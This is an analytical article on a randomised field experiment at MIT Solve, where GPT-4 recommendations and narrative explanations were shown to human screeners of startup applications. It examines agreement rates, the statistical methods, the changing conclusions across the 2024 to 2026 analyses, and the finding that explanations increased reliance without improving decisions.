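# The MIT Solve field experiment on AI explanations in startup screening (Lane, Boussioux, Ayoubi and colleagues)

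## Spring 2024: the screening task, the AI adviser and the experiment

The MIT Solve field experiment was a randomised study of how people use a language model's advice when they screen applications to a startup competition. Researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve ran it between April 30 and June 21, 2024. MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social entrepreneurs. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI's written reasons help people check its recommendations. The reasons made people follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejecting an application on a matter of judgment. The AI's recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding reasons brought no further improvement.

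Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first reported results in August 2024, in a Harvard Business School working paper titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. A short conference paper by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) shares its title and some of its authors. In 2025 the team presented a further analysis of the same 3,002 decisions as *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the working paper, they had asked how explanations influence a decision and whether that influence depends on the type of criterion or the person's expertise. By 2025 their emphasis had shifted, and they opened by asking whether explanations strengthen or weaken human oversight.

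### How MIT Solve screens applications

MIT Solve started in 2015 and holds yearly competitions, the Global Challenges, on climate, learning, health, economic prosperity and Indigenous communities. It calls an application by a startup or project a *solution*. Selected applicants receive $10,000, nine months of coaching and other support, and access to further grants and investment.

Selection runs in stages. Staff first screen every solution and reject about half. The rest become semi-finalists, and outside judges choose the finalists from them. Finalists pitch to a panel of experts, who pick the winners. The experiment covers only the first stage, where a *screener* decides whether a solution passes to the next round. Screeners do not rank solutions or award money.

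They apply five criteria in a fixed order. The table lists each criterion, how the staff characterize it, and the grounds on which the researchers later told GPT-4, the language model in the experiment, to answer no.

| Criterion | Staff's view | Grounds for a "no" from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible? | Subjective | It is not in English, has only a few words where answers are required, makes no sense, or is offensive or unserious |
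| 2. Is the solution at least at the prototype stage? | Objective | Nobody is yet building a concrete product, service or business model |
| 3. Does it address the challenge question? | Objective | It misses the broad question of the competition |
| 4. Is technology what powers it? | Objective | It would still work without the technology |
| 5. Is it good enough for an external reviewer to spend time on? | Subjective | Reading it would waste the reviewer's time |

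A solution has to meet all five criteria, so screeners check them in order and reject it at the first one it fails. In MIT Solve's ordinary process, two people screen each solution independently and confer only if they disagree.

The *objective criteria* (2, 3 and 4) are those that staff regard as factual, and the *subjective criteria* (1 and 5) are those they regard as matters of opinion or gut instinct. The main result of 2024 depends on this division, which the researchers took from interviews with MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners. The division is rough. Whether an application is in English is plainly a factual question, while criterion 4 asks the screener to imagine a project without its technology.

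Staff wanted help because they had more applications than they could handle. The 2024 competition drew over 2,200 applicants, and the next year's drew more than 2,900. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that reviewing the latter group manually would have taken over 190 hours, or roughly four minutes per applicant.

Wrongly rejecting a solution at this stage does more harm than wrongly passing one. A *false negative*, rejecting a solution that should pass according to the benchmark, normally ends that solution's chances for the year. A *false positive*, passing one that should fail, wastes some of a judge's time, but the judge can still turn the solution down. *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve's account of the screening tool it later deployed, accordingly describes wrong passes as the safer error.

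### How GPT-4 arrived at a recommendation

Work on the AI adviser began in February 2024. The researchers wrote instructions for GPT-4, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, rather than training their own model. They used a separate prompt for each of the five criteria, so the 48 solutions in the experiment took 240 prompts.

Each prompt contained general instructions, the criterion, the text of the challenge, two past cases and the new solution. The past cases were solutions from MIT Solve's 2023 health competition, one that had met the criterion and one that had failed it. Giving a model examples like this, known as *few-shot* prompting, steers it towards an organisation's earlier standards without changing the model.

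The prompt for criterion 4 is typical. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a screener of startup solutions and pass only those that clearly met the criterion. They explained that every solution must include technology, whether new or existing, high-tech or low-tech, and that the answer is no if the solution would still work without it. They directed the model to four parts of the application: what the solution is, what makes it innovative, what core technology powers it, and which technologies it currently uses. GPT-4 had to reason step by step before answering. The output was a table row with the solution's identifier, the reasoning, the probability of a "yes" as a percentage, and the model's confidence in that judgment.

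GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, then an explanation of around 200 words summing it up, and then a score. The order matters because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Lane and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. Even so, they caution that the same prompt and solution may produce different scores and assessments on another run.

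The researchers turned scores into recommendations by setting a threshold of 75% for each criterion. A solution with scores of 95, 90, 90, 85 and 70 (invented figures) would fail because of the last score. They chose 75% to match MIT Solve's aim of screening out more than half of the submissions, and they call the figure "somewhat arbitrary". They also warn that the scores are not true probabilities, only the model's learned way of expressing certainty. With this threshold, GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 solutions. The researchers class 11 of the other 28 as failures on objective criteria and 17 as failures on subjective ones, but their definition doesn't specify how to class a solution that failed both kinds.

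The threshold could also produce a recommendation that did not match its explanation. A score of 70% means that the model leaned towards yes, but it counts as a fail under the rule. Lane and colleagues do not report how many scores fell between 50% and 75%, so it is unclear how often this happened.

In this experiment, a *narrative explanation* is text in which a language model argues for its recommendation; it need not show how the model reached it. Older methods of explainable AI try to show how a model works, for example by estimating how much each input feature affected the output. GPT-4's paragraphs contain no such estimate. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4 produces both its verdict and its reasons by the same process of generating probable text. They imagine a telehealth platform that offers real-time consultations and connects patients with local clinics. GPT-4 might associate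 this with fair access to care even if the applicant never used the word "equity", because training has linked those ideas across its network. A paragraph that mentions the connection is a plausible account of the verdict, but it isn't based on an examination of the network.

GPT-4 writes its reasoning before it gives a score, so the words it has already written affect the score. The reasoning is therefore one cause of the recommendation, but it may leave out others, and a screener cannot tell which.

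MIT Solve's later tool, a successor to the experimental system, gives some idea of how much verdicts and reasons can differ in quality. Staff agreed with 70 of the 80 pass and fail decisions they audited. But when staff and the tool had both rejected a solution, staff found at least one of the tool's selected failure reasons incorrect 53% of the time. Its written rationales were better, with staff judging 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

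### Who took part, and what they saw

Submissions to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge closed on April 23. The researchers drew 48 of the 531 submissions at random and recruited 228 people to screen them. They counted 72 of these people as experts because of their ties to MIT Solve, whether or not they had medical training or a record of investing in startups. Twenty were MIT Solve staff, and 52 were its semi-finalist reviewers and other affiliates. The other 156 were "community screeners": 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 participants in the Aspire Leaders Program, which serves low-income students and recent graduates who were the first in their families to go to college.

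More than two thirds of the 228 evaluators were students or recent graduates from outside MIT Solve, though Wright (2026), in the press account *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes them all as experienced. Wagh and Hanna correctly write in *The Future of Grant Making* that the reviewers ranged "from very experienced to not experienced at all". Pooja Wagh, of MIT Solve, is one of the experiment's authors. The experts screened more solutions per head, so they made about 42% of the decisions.

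The experiment had three conditions:

- In the *human-only condition*, the control, screeners saw no AI recommendation.
- In the *black-box condition* they saw the AI's pass or fail recommendation on each criterion, without reasons.
- In the *narrative condition* they saw the same recommendations with a written explanation for each.

Screeners could always see the full application and the criteria definitions, and they knew the advice came from an AI.

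Each person worked in two of the three conditions, chosen and ordered at random, which makes six possible sequences. People screened 5 to 15 solutions in each condition, depending on the length of their session. Because a habitually strict screener is strict in both conditions, this design makes it less likely that personal strictness will be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The drawback is that the first condition may affect judgments in the second. For example, someone who has just read a dozen stern explanations may judge more sternly when working alone. The statistical models account for whether a condition came first or second, but not for which condition preceded it.

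A session took 60 to 90 minutes, including a 12-minute introduction. Participants first practised on three solutions from the 2023 competition, using the human-only version of the website. For each solution after that, they chose pass or fail, named the failed criterion if they chose fail, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A clock on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes. Undergraduates received course credit and the others received $15 to $20, depending on their group and the length of the session, with no bonus for correct decisions.

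The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person. Each solution received about 63 decisions on average, with about 24 from the human-only condition and 21 from each of the conditions with AI. It would get two in MIT Solve's own process. The larger number allows a fairly precise comparison of how the same solution fared with and without AI advice.

The researchers preregistered their plan for the experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of randomised trials. The summary there gives a planned sample of around 400 participants, but only 228 took part. It lists the duration and consistency of evaluations, the evaluators' confidence and the quality of decisions as outcomes. It does not mention the contrast between objective and subjective criteria, which is prominent in the working paper.

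*Agreement* is the share of decisions that match the AI's recommendation, whether or not the screener saw it. The agreement rate in the human-only condition therefore serves as the baseline. An *override* is a decision against the AI's recommendation, and it is *productive* if it is correct. *Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong. Agreement and overrides can be counted from the screeners' choices alone, but identifying productive overrides and over-reliance requires a benchmark for the correct decision. The later analyses use an independent panel of experts as that benchmark.

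### Limits of the design

Screeners in all three conditions, including the human-only control, could open a tab with an AI-generated summary of the solution. Comparisons with the control therefore measure the effect of adding recommendations for people who may already have read an AI summary. The effect of AI help as a whole could be larger or smaller. This is less of a problem when comparing the black-box and narrative conditions, since the summary was available in both.

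GPT-4 produced its recommendations and explanations in advance, and everyone who saw advice on a given solution saw the same recommendations. This let the researchers vet the material and kept the treatment uniform. But screeners could not question the AI, ask where in the application it had found something, or request the opposing case. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that an interactive system might have encouraged more critical thinking, though with less consistency. The experiment tested written explanations, and a conversation with the adviser might work differently.

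Screeners also had only two and a half minutes per application, less than the roughly four minutes implied by MIT Solve's later estimate of its workload. If each of the five explanations ran to 200 words, a screener in the narrative condition had about 1,000 words of argument to read on top of the application, more than most people can read in that time. Such haste encourages skimming and shortcuts. It may be realistic for an overworked office, but it gives screeners little chance to use the explanations for careful checking. Because all screeners had the same time limit, the experiment is also a poor test of whether AI saves time, one of the outcomes in the registered plan.

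The researchers set the AI to be stricter than the people it advised. Their prompt told GPT-4 to reject any doubtful solution, and the 75% threshold also made it stricter. It recommended passing 42% of the solutions, while screeners in the human-only condition passed 68%. Most disagreements were therefore over solutions that people would have passed and the AI would have rejected, so following the AI more often largely meant rejecting more solutions. Lane and colleagues say this gap probably affected how people responded to the AI, and that people might have responded differently to an adviser whose views were closer to their own or further from them. The evidence on subjective rejections is even more limited, because it comes from 17 solutions in a single health competition.

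## The 2024 analysis: how recommendations and narratives changed decisions

Screeners rejected more solutions when they could see GPT-4's recommendations, and still more when they could also read its explanations. They passed 68% of solutions in the human-only condition, 62% in the black-box condition and 57% in the narrative condition. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 54%, 73% and 75%, respectively.

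The human-only figure is the baseline, so the advice accounts for about 20 points of agreement in the other two conditions. Lane and colleagues also report 67% agreement across all 3,002 decisions, but about a third of those decisions came from people who saw no recommendation. Among people who did see one, agreement was about 74%. A blog post by the technology consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, mistakenly presents the 67% as the rate at which evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations.

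The detailed figures fit the idea that screeners moved towards the AI's verdicts better than the idea that it made them more critical in general. When GPT-4 recommended passing a solution, people who saw the recommendation passed it 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not. When it recommended rejection, the share who also rejected rose from 38% to 60% with the recommendation alone and 65% with the narrative. If screeners had become stricter in general, they would have passed fewer solutions of both kinds. Total rejections rose because GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 solutions. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* instead favours the view that the AI made people more critical, and describes the assisted screeners as more discerning.

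### Effects by type of recommendation

Lane and colleagues estimated the effects with a *linear probability model*, which is ordinary linear regression applied to a yes-or-no outcome. Each decision counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and the model predicts the probability of a pass. Its simplest version here is:

probability of a pass = 0.683 − 0.065 × B − 0.115 × N

B is 1 for a decision in the black-box condition and N is 1 for a decision in the narrative condition; otherwise they are 0. A human-only decision therefore has a 68.3% chance of being a pass, and a narrative one 56.8%. With only these terms, the equation restates the averages. Adding a term for each solution limits the comparison to decisions about the same application, and adding a term for each screener limits it to the same person's decisions in different conditions. The researchers chose this model over logistic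 regression, the usual alternative, mainly because its coefficients can be read directly as percentage points.

They then fitted the model separately for each type of recommendation. The table gives the pass rates before any adjustment.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Solutions | Decisions | Human-only | Black-box | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 1,264 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 720 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
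| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 1,018 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 recommended passing a solution, either kind of advice raised the pass rate by 10.4 points. When it recommended failing a solution on objective criteria, the bare recommendation lowered the pass rate by 22.9 points and the narrative lowered it by 19.6, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.689). The two differed significantly only when GPT-4 recommended failing a solution on subjective criteria, where the bare recommendation lowered the pass rate by 20.3 points and the narrative lowered it by 31.8 (p = 0.006).

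Suppose 100 people screen a solution that GPT-4 would reject on subjective grounds. About 76 pass it if they work unaided, about 56 if they see only the recommendation, and 44 or 45 if they also see the narrative. Adding the narrative therefore changes the majority verdict from pass to reject. Lane and colleagues describe the full effect as making people 41.7% more likely to fail a solution, but that figure is the relative fall in the pass rate. The chance of rejection more than doubled, from 23.7% to 55.5%.

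Unaided screeners passed these 17 solutions almost as often as the 20 that GPT-4 recommended passing, so they often disagreed with GPT-4 about whether an application was good enough to read. The bare recommendation removed about 47% of the disagreement when GPT-4 recommended a pass, 56% on objective failures and only 27% on subjective ones. Adding the narrative raised the last figure to 42%. On this measure, people were most reluctant to follow a bare recommendation on a matter of opinion, and the written reasons reduced that reluctance but did not make people more compliant on subjective matters than on factual ones.

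The table labels failures by GPT-4's grounds, but screeners often rejected solutions on different grounds, which complicates the contrast between subjective and objective failures. For the subjective failures, rejections on subjective grounds rose from 4% of decisions in the human-only condition to 11% and then 15% in the two AI conditions, while rejections on objective grounds stayed at 4%. The pattern is less clear for the objective failures. In the narrative condition, screeners rejected these solutions on objective grounds in 11% of decisions and on subjective grounds in 9%, so nearly half of those who rejected them gave a subjective reason even though GPT-4 had cited a factual failing.

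### How well the statistics support the contrast

Lane and colleagues claim that narratives had a larger overall effect than bare recommendations, citing a test result of F(2,2999) = 14.5, with p below 0.001. The 2 in brackets is the number of equalities the test checks at once, and comparing the two kinds of advice with each other requires only one. A test of two equalities checks whether all three pass rates are equal, and the model's published fit gives almost exactly this F value for that test. The result therefore shows that advice of some kind mattered, but not that the two kinds differed.

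The proper comparison, between the two AI conditions, gives a weaker result. The overall gap is 5 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate) of a little over 2 points, which would give a p-value of around 0.02. Part of the gap also comes from chance differences in which solutions were screened, because 45% of the black-box decisions concerned solutions that GPT-4 recommended passing, against 41% of the narrative ones. In a model with terms for each solution and each screener, the gap shrinks to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The only evidence that narratives add anything comes from the subjective failures.

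There, the narrative lowers the pass rate by 10 to 13 points more than the bare recommendation does, whichever terms the researchers add, so a few unusually strict people in the narrative condition are unlikely to explain the difference. The p-value of 0.006 looks slightly conservative. It is larger than the coefficients would give for a single comparison, which suggests that the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

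Each person screened many solutions and many people screened each solution, so the decisions come in groups, which the p-value ignores. Researchers usually allow for this by *clustering* their standard errors, which treats decisions from the same group as partly repeating one another. Lane and colleagues do not mention clustering, and their printed errors match the formula for independent decisions. Clustering by person might change little, since everyone worked in two conditions, but clustering by solution could matter more because the 1,018 decisions on subjective failures concern only 17 applications. If GPT-4 happened to write very persuasive rejections of four or five of them, the average effect would be real for this set of applications but a poor guide to another set.

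Lane and colleagues also concluded that the type of criterion matters without testing whether the effect of narratives differed between subjective and objective failures. They found a significant gap between narrative and bare advice on subjective failures and no significant gap on objective ones, but this can happen even when the two gaps are nearly the same size. The estimate for objective failures is imprecise, compatible with anything from narratives lowering the pass rate by about 5 points to raising it by about 11. There was also less room for a further effect, because 82% of screeners already rejected these solutions on the bare recommendation.

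The published tables allow a rough version of the missing test. The narrative lowered the pass rate by an extra 11.5 points on subjective failures and raised it by 3.3 points on objective ones. The difference is 14.8 points, with a standard error between 5 and 6, which would be significant at the 5% level if the decisions were independent. The difference is therefore probably more than noise in this sample, though it is based on only 28 solutions.

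### Experts and non-experts

Lane and colleagues state in their abstract that the effects were consistent across experts and non-experts, and in the conference paper they extend this to "all expertise levels". In most of their models, the difference between the groups is not significant. The exception is solutions that GPT-4 recommended passing. For these, the narrative raised the experts' pass rate by about 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the non-experts' by about 16. The recommendation alone raised the experts' pass rate by about 7 points and the non-experts' by about 13.

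The other differences between experts and non-experts are sizable but uncertain. On subjective failures, the bare recommendation lowered the pass rate by 12 percentage points among experts and 23 among non-experts, while the narrative lowered it by 27 and 34. The standard error on each of these differences between groups is about 7 points. In the models with a term for each solution, non-experts followed GPT-4 more than experts did in all six comparisons (three types of recommendation, each with two kinds of advice). Adding a term for each screener removes the difference on subjective failures almost entirely, so it may reflect which individuals landed in which condition. The data don't settle whether expertise protects people from persuasive advice, but any protection was incomplete, since experts also rejected far more of the subjective failures after reading the narratives.

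In an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, one of the paper's two lead authors, described a sharper difference between experts and non-experts. He said experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them, so they saved no time. The 2024 tables only loosely support this. Experts took about 13 seconds longer per solution than non-experts, but the published model does not separate the conditions, so they could have spent the extra time reading the application.

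### Time and mouse clicks

Decision times were nearly the same in all three conditions. People in the narrative condition took 2 seconds less per solution than people in the human-only condition, with a standard error of 4 seconds. They must have skimmed or skipped the explanations, or spent less time on the application in order to read them. The second possibility would fit the worry that narratives replace people's own checking, but we can't tell from the times alone which happened. The order of the conditions made far more difference. In their second condition, people were about 25 seconds faster per solution and their pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower.

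Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks, but only in sessions 2 to 4, which leaves out the 20 MIT Solve staff and about a third of the decisions. They treat the logarithm of all the clicks a person made on the website while screening a solution as a sign of engagement. They conclude that screeners who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's objective rejections overrode them more often, particularly in the narrative condition.

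In the narrative condition, people who clicked more overrode GPT-4 slightly less on objective failures, where passing a solution counts as an override. Each one-unit increase in log clicks goes with a 39.4-point fall in the pass rate in the human-only condition. The fall is 28.5 points smaller in the narrative condition, at 10.9 points. Doubling the clicks therefore goes with a drop of about 27 points for people working unaided and about 8 points for people with narratives. The researchers described this weaker link between clicking and rejecting as a link between clicking and overriding, which their own table contradicts.

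On subjective failures, more clicking was associated with more rejection in every condition, most strongly in the black-box condition. Lane and colleagues suggest that people given only a verdict had to investigate the reasons, while a narrative made further investigation unnecessary. That is plausible, but the slopes in the two AI conditions are too close, given their standard errors, to show a difference. Lane and colleagues also interpret the coefficients as changes in log odds, the scale used in logistic regression. They therefore report the first coefficient, −0.203, as an 18% reduction in the odds of a pass, but in a linear model it means a fall of 20.3 percentage points.

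The click measure would be flawed even if the arithmetic were correct. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but not to numbers of clicks, so a doubtful application may lead people both to click more and to reject it. Rejecting an application also takes at least one extra click, because the screener has to name the failed criterion, and this alone could explain part of the link between clicks and rejections. A count of all clicks also doesn't distinguish someone checking GPT-4's argument against the application from someone who is lost on the page.

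### "AI interaction expertise" and the interviews

Based on the clicks, Lane and colleagues propose that evaluators need *AI interaction expertise*, the ability to interpret, question and use an AI's output, which differs from knowledge of the field. The Harvard Business School AI Institute goes further and reports that screeners who engaged deeply were better able to integrate the AI's insights into their decisions.

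A separate skill of this kind is a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers did not measure it, so the experiment gives no direct evidence for it. They asked participants how often they used generative AI and whether they had used it for decisions before, but used the answers only to check that the conditions were comparable. A better test would have compared how experienced and inexperienced users responded to the narratives. Participants who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to go along with a recommended pass. Lane and colleagues take this as a hint that these participants lacked the expertise to question the advice. However, the survey came after the screening, so participants may have reported trust because they had just agreed with the AI.

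The researchers also interviewed 11 members of MIT Solve's staff, whose clicks they had not recorded. The interviews therefore cannot explain the click data, but they are more useful for explaining why unaided screeners and GPT-4 disagreed so much about subjective failures. Screeners said they tend to give a solution the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear objective reason to reject it, whereas the researchers had told GPT-4 to do the opposite. Lane and colleagues add that the model may have missed nuances of the field. Some interviewees also talked about the AI as if it reasoned like a person, and the researchers recommend training to correct this.

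Several interviewees wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues favor this idea, especially for subjective criteria, though they expect it to take screeners more time and effort. They also suggest that the AI give direct, text-based reasons for objective criteria and more tentative reasons, perhaps from several perspectives, for subjective ones. The experiment did not test either suggestion.

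## The 2025 and 2026 analyses: whether the decisions became better

Agreement with the AI rose from 54% without advice to about 74% with it, so the advice influenced people. Following the advice is over-reliance only when the AI is wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show how often people followed wrong advice. The table compares two invented screeners who each make 100 decisions with the help of an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

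| Invented example | AI right, screener follows | AI right, screener overrides | AI wrong, screener follows | AI wrong, screener overrides | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 85 |
| Screener B | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 65 |

A and B agree with the AI equally often, but A makes 15 productive overrides and B makes only 5. In the real experiment, agreement was 73% in the black-box condition and 75% in the narrative condition. Determining which group decided better also requires an outside judgment of which solutions deserved to pass.

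### Three versions of the quality finding

The researchers first made such a comparison in a supplement to the 2024 working paper. MIT Solve judges, working separately from the screeners, each rated six of the 48 solutions for alignment, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. Lane and colleagues averaged the ratings for each solution and used a regression to compare the solutions that screeners passed with those they rejected. A wider gap in ratings means the screeners' choices matched the judges' opinions better. The gaps below are in rating points, calculated from the published coefficients.

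| Quality rated | Human-only | Black-box | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice widened the gap on all four qualities. The improvement was modest. Solutions that people passed with advice averaged 0.07 to 0.16 rating points higher than those that people passed unaided.

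Lane and colleagues concluded that the black-box group had outperformed both the human-only group and the narrative group. Their figures support only the first comparison. The narrative group did slightly better on feasibility, and the black-box group's largest lead over it, about 0.065 points, is only a little more than the likely standard error of that difference. The researchers published no direct test between these two groups. Their standard errors are probably also too small, because the 3,002 decisions share only 48 average ratings of each quality.

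In 2025 Lane and colleagues changed their conclusion, writing that both AI conditions had outperformed human-only screening and that narratives brought no improvement over bare recommendations. This fits the 2024 figures better than the original conclusion did. Charles Ayoubi, a co-author, described a similar comparison in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. He said that with AI recommendations, the solutions people passed usually got better grades from experts and the ones they rejected got lower grades.

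The title changed in the same period. Lane's October 2024 seminar at UMass still had a hopeful title, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?*, and Lane lists a first prize in a 2025 Wharton competition for *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. By August 2025, Lane and colleagues were using the "oversight paradox" title. The Harvard working paper kept its number, 25-001, and its original date of August 2024, so a citation by number can refer to either analysis.

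The 2026 version has a different conclusion again, at least in its wording. Wright quotes the researchers as finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". This could mean that narratives add nothing to the benefit of a bare recommendation, which was the 2025 finding. It could also mean that people with narratives did no better than people with no advice. Okoone reads it the second way, writing that adding an explanation removed the improvement. That would be a much stronger result and would need a direct comparison of the two AI conditions.

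The measure of quality changed too. According to Okoone, the researchers classed each decision as correct, a false positive or a false negative against a benchmark from four human experts. The 2024 supplement compared average ratings and did not class any decision as right or wrong. The two methods can give different results from the same opinions. If solutions rated 3.5 or higher should pass, a screener who rejects one rated 3.6 and passes one rated 3.4 has made two errors, but reversing both decisions would barely change the average ratings.

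The four experts may not be the 2024 judges. Four judges rating six solutions each could have covered at most 24 of the 48. Either the team collected new ratings, or "four experts" means four per solution, which would take 32 people at six solutions each. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports which is the case, or how the team turned the experts' opinions into pass and fail verdicts, so it is unclear whether the 2026 result differs because of new ratings, a new method or only new wording.

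### The oversight paradox

In this experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but did not improve their decisions. Organisations often ask for explanations so that people can check an AI's advice and reject it when it is wrong. Lane and colleagues call this result the *human-AI oversight paradox* and tie it to rapid screening, where people have many applications and little time for each.

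In their headline result, screeners in the two AI conditions were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations than those in the human-only condition. This difference mostly reflects the effect of seeing a recommendation. Testing for the paradox requires comparing the two AI conditions in cases where GPT-4 was wrong.

In the podcast, Ayoubi gave the only published figures of that kind. They concern solutions that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but the experts rated highly. Screeners overrode the AI on these solutions 80% of the time in the black-box condition, but only 40% of the time in the narrative condition. Overriding a rejection means passing the solution, so the rate of wrongful rejections in this group rose from 20% to 60%.

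The group must have been small. Across all 28 solutions that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, the override rate fell only from 40% with bare recommendations to 35% with narratives, so a person who screened all 28 would pass about 1.4 fewer solutions with narratives. A 40-point fall on one highly rated solution accounts for 0.4 of that, so three such solutions account for nearly all of it. There can't have been more than three or four highly rated solutions in the group unless narratives also made people override GPT-4 more often on its other rejections. This estimate is rough because Ayoubi's percentages are round numbers and some solutions had more screeners than others.

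Each solution had about 21 screeners in each condition, so three solutions would still give over 60 decisions per condition, enough to make chance differences between screeners an unlikely explanation. But the result would then depend on how GPT-4 happened to argue against those three applications. Ayoubi also gave no figure for the human-only condition, so the podcast figures don't show whether people with narratives did worse on these solutions than people with no advice, or by how much.

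By the same arithmetic, narratives could change the kinds of errors people made without changing their overall accuracy. If the group contained two highly rated solutions, narratives would cause 0.8 extra wrongful rejections per person and about 0.6 extra rightful ones, which would nearly cancel out. The press accounts of the 2026 version describe such a shift. Okoone reports that narratives reduced false positives and "substantially" increased false negatives, but neither Okoone nor Wright gives the rates.

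### Whether narratives replaced checking

The researchers' explanation is that people accept a fluent argument instead of checking the application themselves. Wright quotes them as writing that narratives suppress productive overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". They also cite the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. A screener who has read a coherent case against a solution may feel they know why it should fail, even if they have not checked whether the case is true.

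In Ayoubi's figures, overrides with narratives fell by 40 points on the highly rated solutions, where GPT-4 was wrong, but by only 5 points on its rejections as a whole. This suggests that narratives made people worse at spotting the AI's mistakes, though it doesn't show that less checking was the cause. A simpler explanation is that narratives make people give the AI's advice more weight, but that would reduce overrides whether GPT-4 was right or wrong, so people would avoid some errors and make others.

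There is little direct evidence on whether people checked the applications less when they had narratives. In the 2024 data, the number of mouse clicks per solution differed only slightly between the three conditions (p = 0.09), and decision times were nearly equal. The tracking software also recorded how long people spent on particular parts of the website. If narratives replace checking, people who have them should spend less time on the application itself, but neither press account of the 2026 version makes this comparison.

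In the 2025 conference paper, Lane and colleagues attribute the increased agreement to how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across criteria. They suggest that people used coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether the AI was right. Neither the abstract nor the press accounts describe how they measured persuasiveness or consistency.

The experiment cannot easily show that people agreed with GPT-4 because its narratives were persuasive or consistent. The researchers randomly assigned people to see narratives or not, but they did not randomly make some narratives more persuasive than others. GPT-4 can write a more persuasive rejection when an application has obvious faults, but people would be more likely to reject that application anyway. Similarly, GPT-4 assessed the five criteria in separate prompts, so people may have good reason to take a fault seriously when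 several explanations mention it. This is weaker evidence than agreement between several people, because the same model wrote all five explanations and may have misread the application in the same way each time. A cleaner test would give people persuasive and clumsy versions of the same argument about the same solution.

Narratives had the most influence when they supported rejection. Okoone reports that the researchers point to *negativity bias*, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news, as an explanation. Rejection can also feel like the safer choice, since it commits the organisation to nothing and a ready-made argument makes it easy to justify. These explanations are plausible, but GPT-4's strictness could produce much of the same asymmetry. Unaided screeners already passed 78% of the solutions that GPT-4 recommended passing, so its advice had few chances to make them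 pass a weak one. A lenient model paired with strict screeners might have increased false positives instead.

### What the experts' verdicts can measure

The researchers cite examples of both kinds of error: Google Glass and Amazon's Fire Phone, which went ahead and failed, and Xerox's early Ethernet and PostScript projects, which the company ended. Later events revealed those mistakes, but the experiment classifies a rejection as a false negative based only on the experts' opinion, and nobody yet knows whether the experts were right. Lane and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the truth about creative work is often "elusive", and that its quality can be hard to measure even after the idea has been put into practice.

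The experts still provide a useful standard because they evaluated the solutions in depth, whereas the screeners had two and a half minutes. MIT Solve's next stage also relies on the opinions of outside judges, so a screener who rejects a solution those judges would have liked has probably failed at the task. But four experts can split evenly, and a different four might judge borderline solutions differently. That uncertainty matters more if the main result depends on only a few applications.

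The experts may also have used different criteria from the screeners. The 2024 judges rated qualities such as innovativeness and impact, while the screeners had to reject any solution that failed one of five criteria. An innovative solution with no prototype could earn high ratings and still deserve rejection under MIT Solve's rules. If the 2026 benchmark used similar ratings, some rejections counted as false negatives may have been correct under those rules.

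Lane and colleagues also warn in the 2025 abstract that narratives may filter out transformative innovations that do not fit standard ways of evaluating ideas. They word this as a possibility, and the benchmark can't confirm it because it relies on expert ratings, and experts might also rate a truly unconventional idea poorly. Testing the claim would require following both accepted and rejected startups for years. The results would still be difficult to interpret, because MIT Solve gives the winners money and coaching, which could make them more successful.

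How much harm the narratives did also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding narratives to 100 decisions prevents four false positives and causes four false negatives. Accuracy stays the same, but if losing a good solution is ten times as bad as wasting a judge's time, the organisation ends up worse off by the equivalent of 36 wasted reviews. In fraud detection, by contrast, letting a fraudulent case through may do far more damage than investigating an honest one. Okoone reports that the researchers name fraud detection, compliance screening and quality control as settings where explanations that make people more cautious could be useful.

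## Later experiments on whether AI explanations help people catch errors

In the MIT Solve experiment, narrative explanations increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions. This was one experiment, with 48 applications and no certain right answers. Later experiments mostly use tasks with a known answer, so researchers can see directly how people respond to wrong advice.

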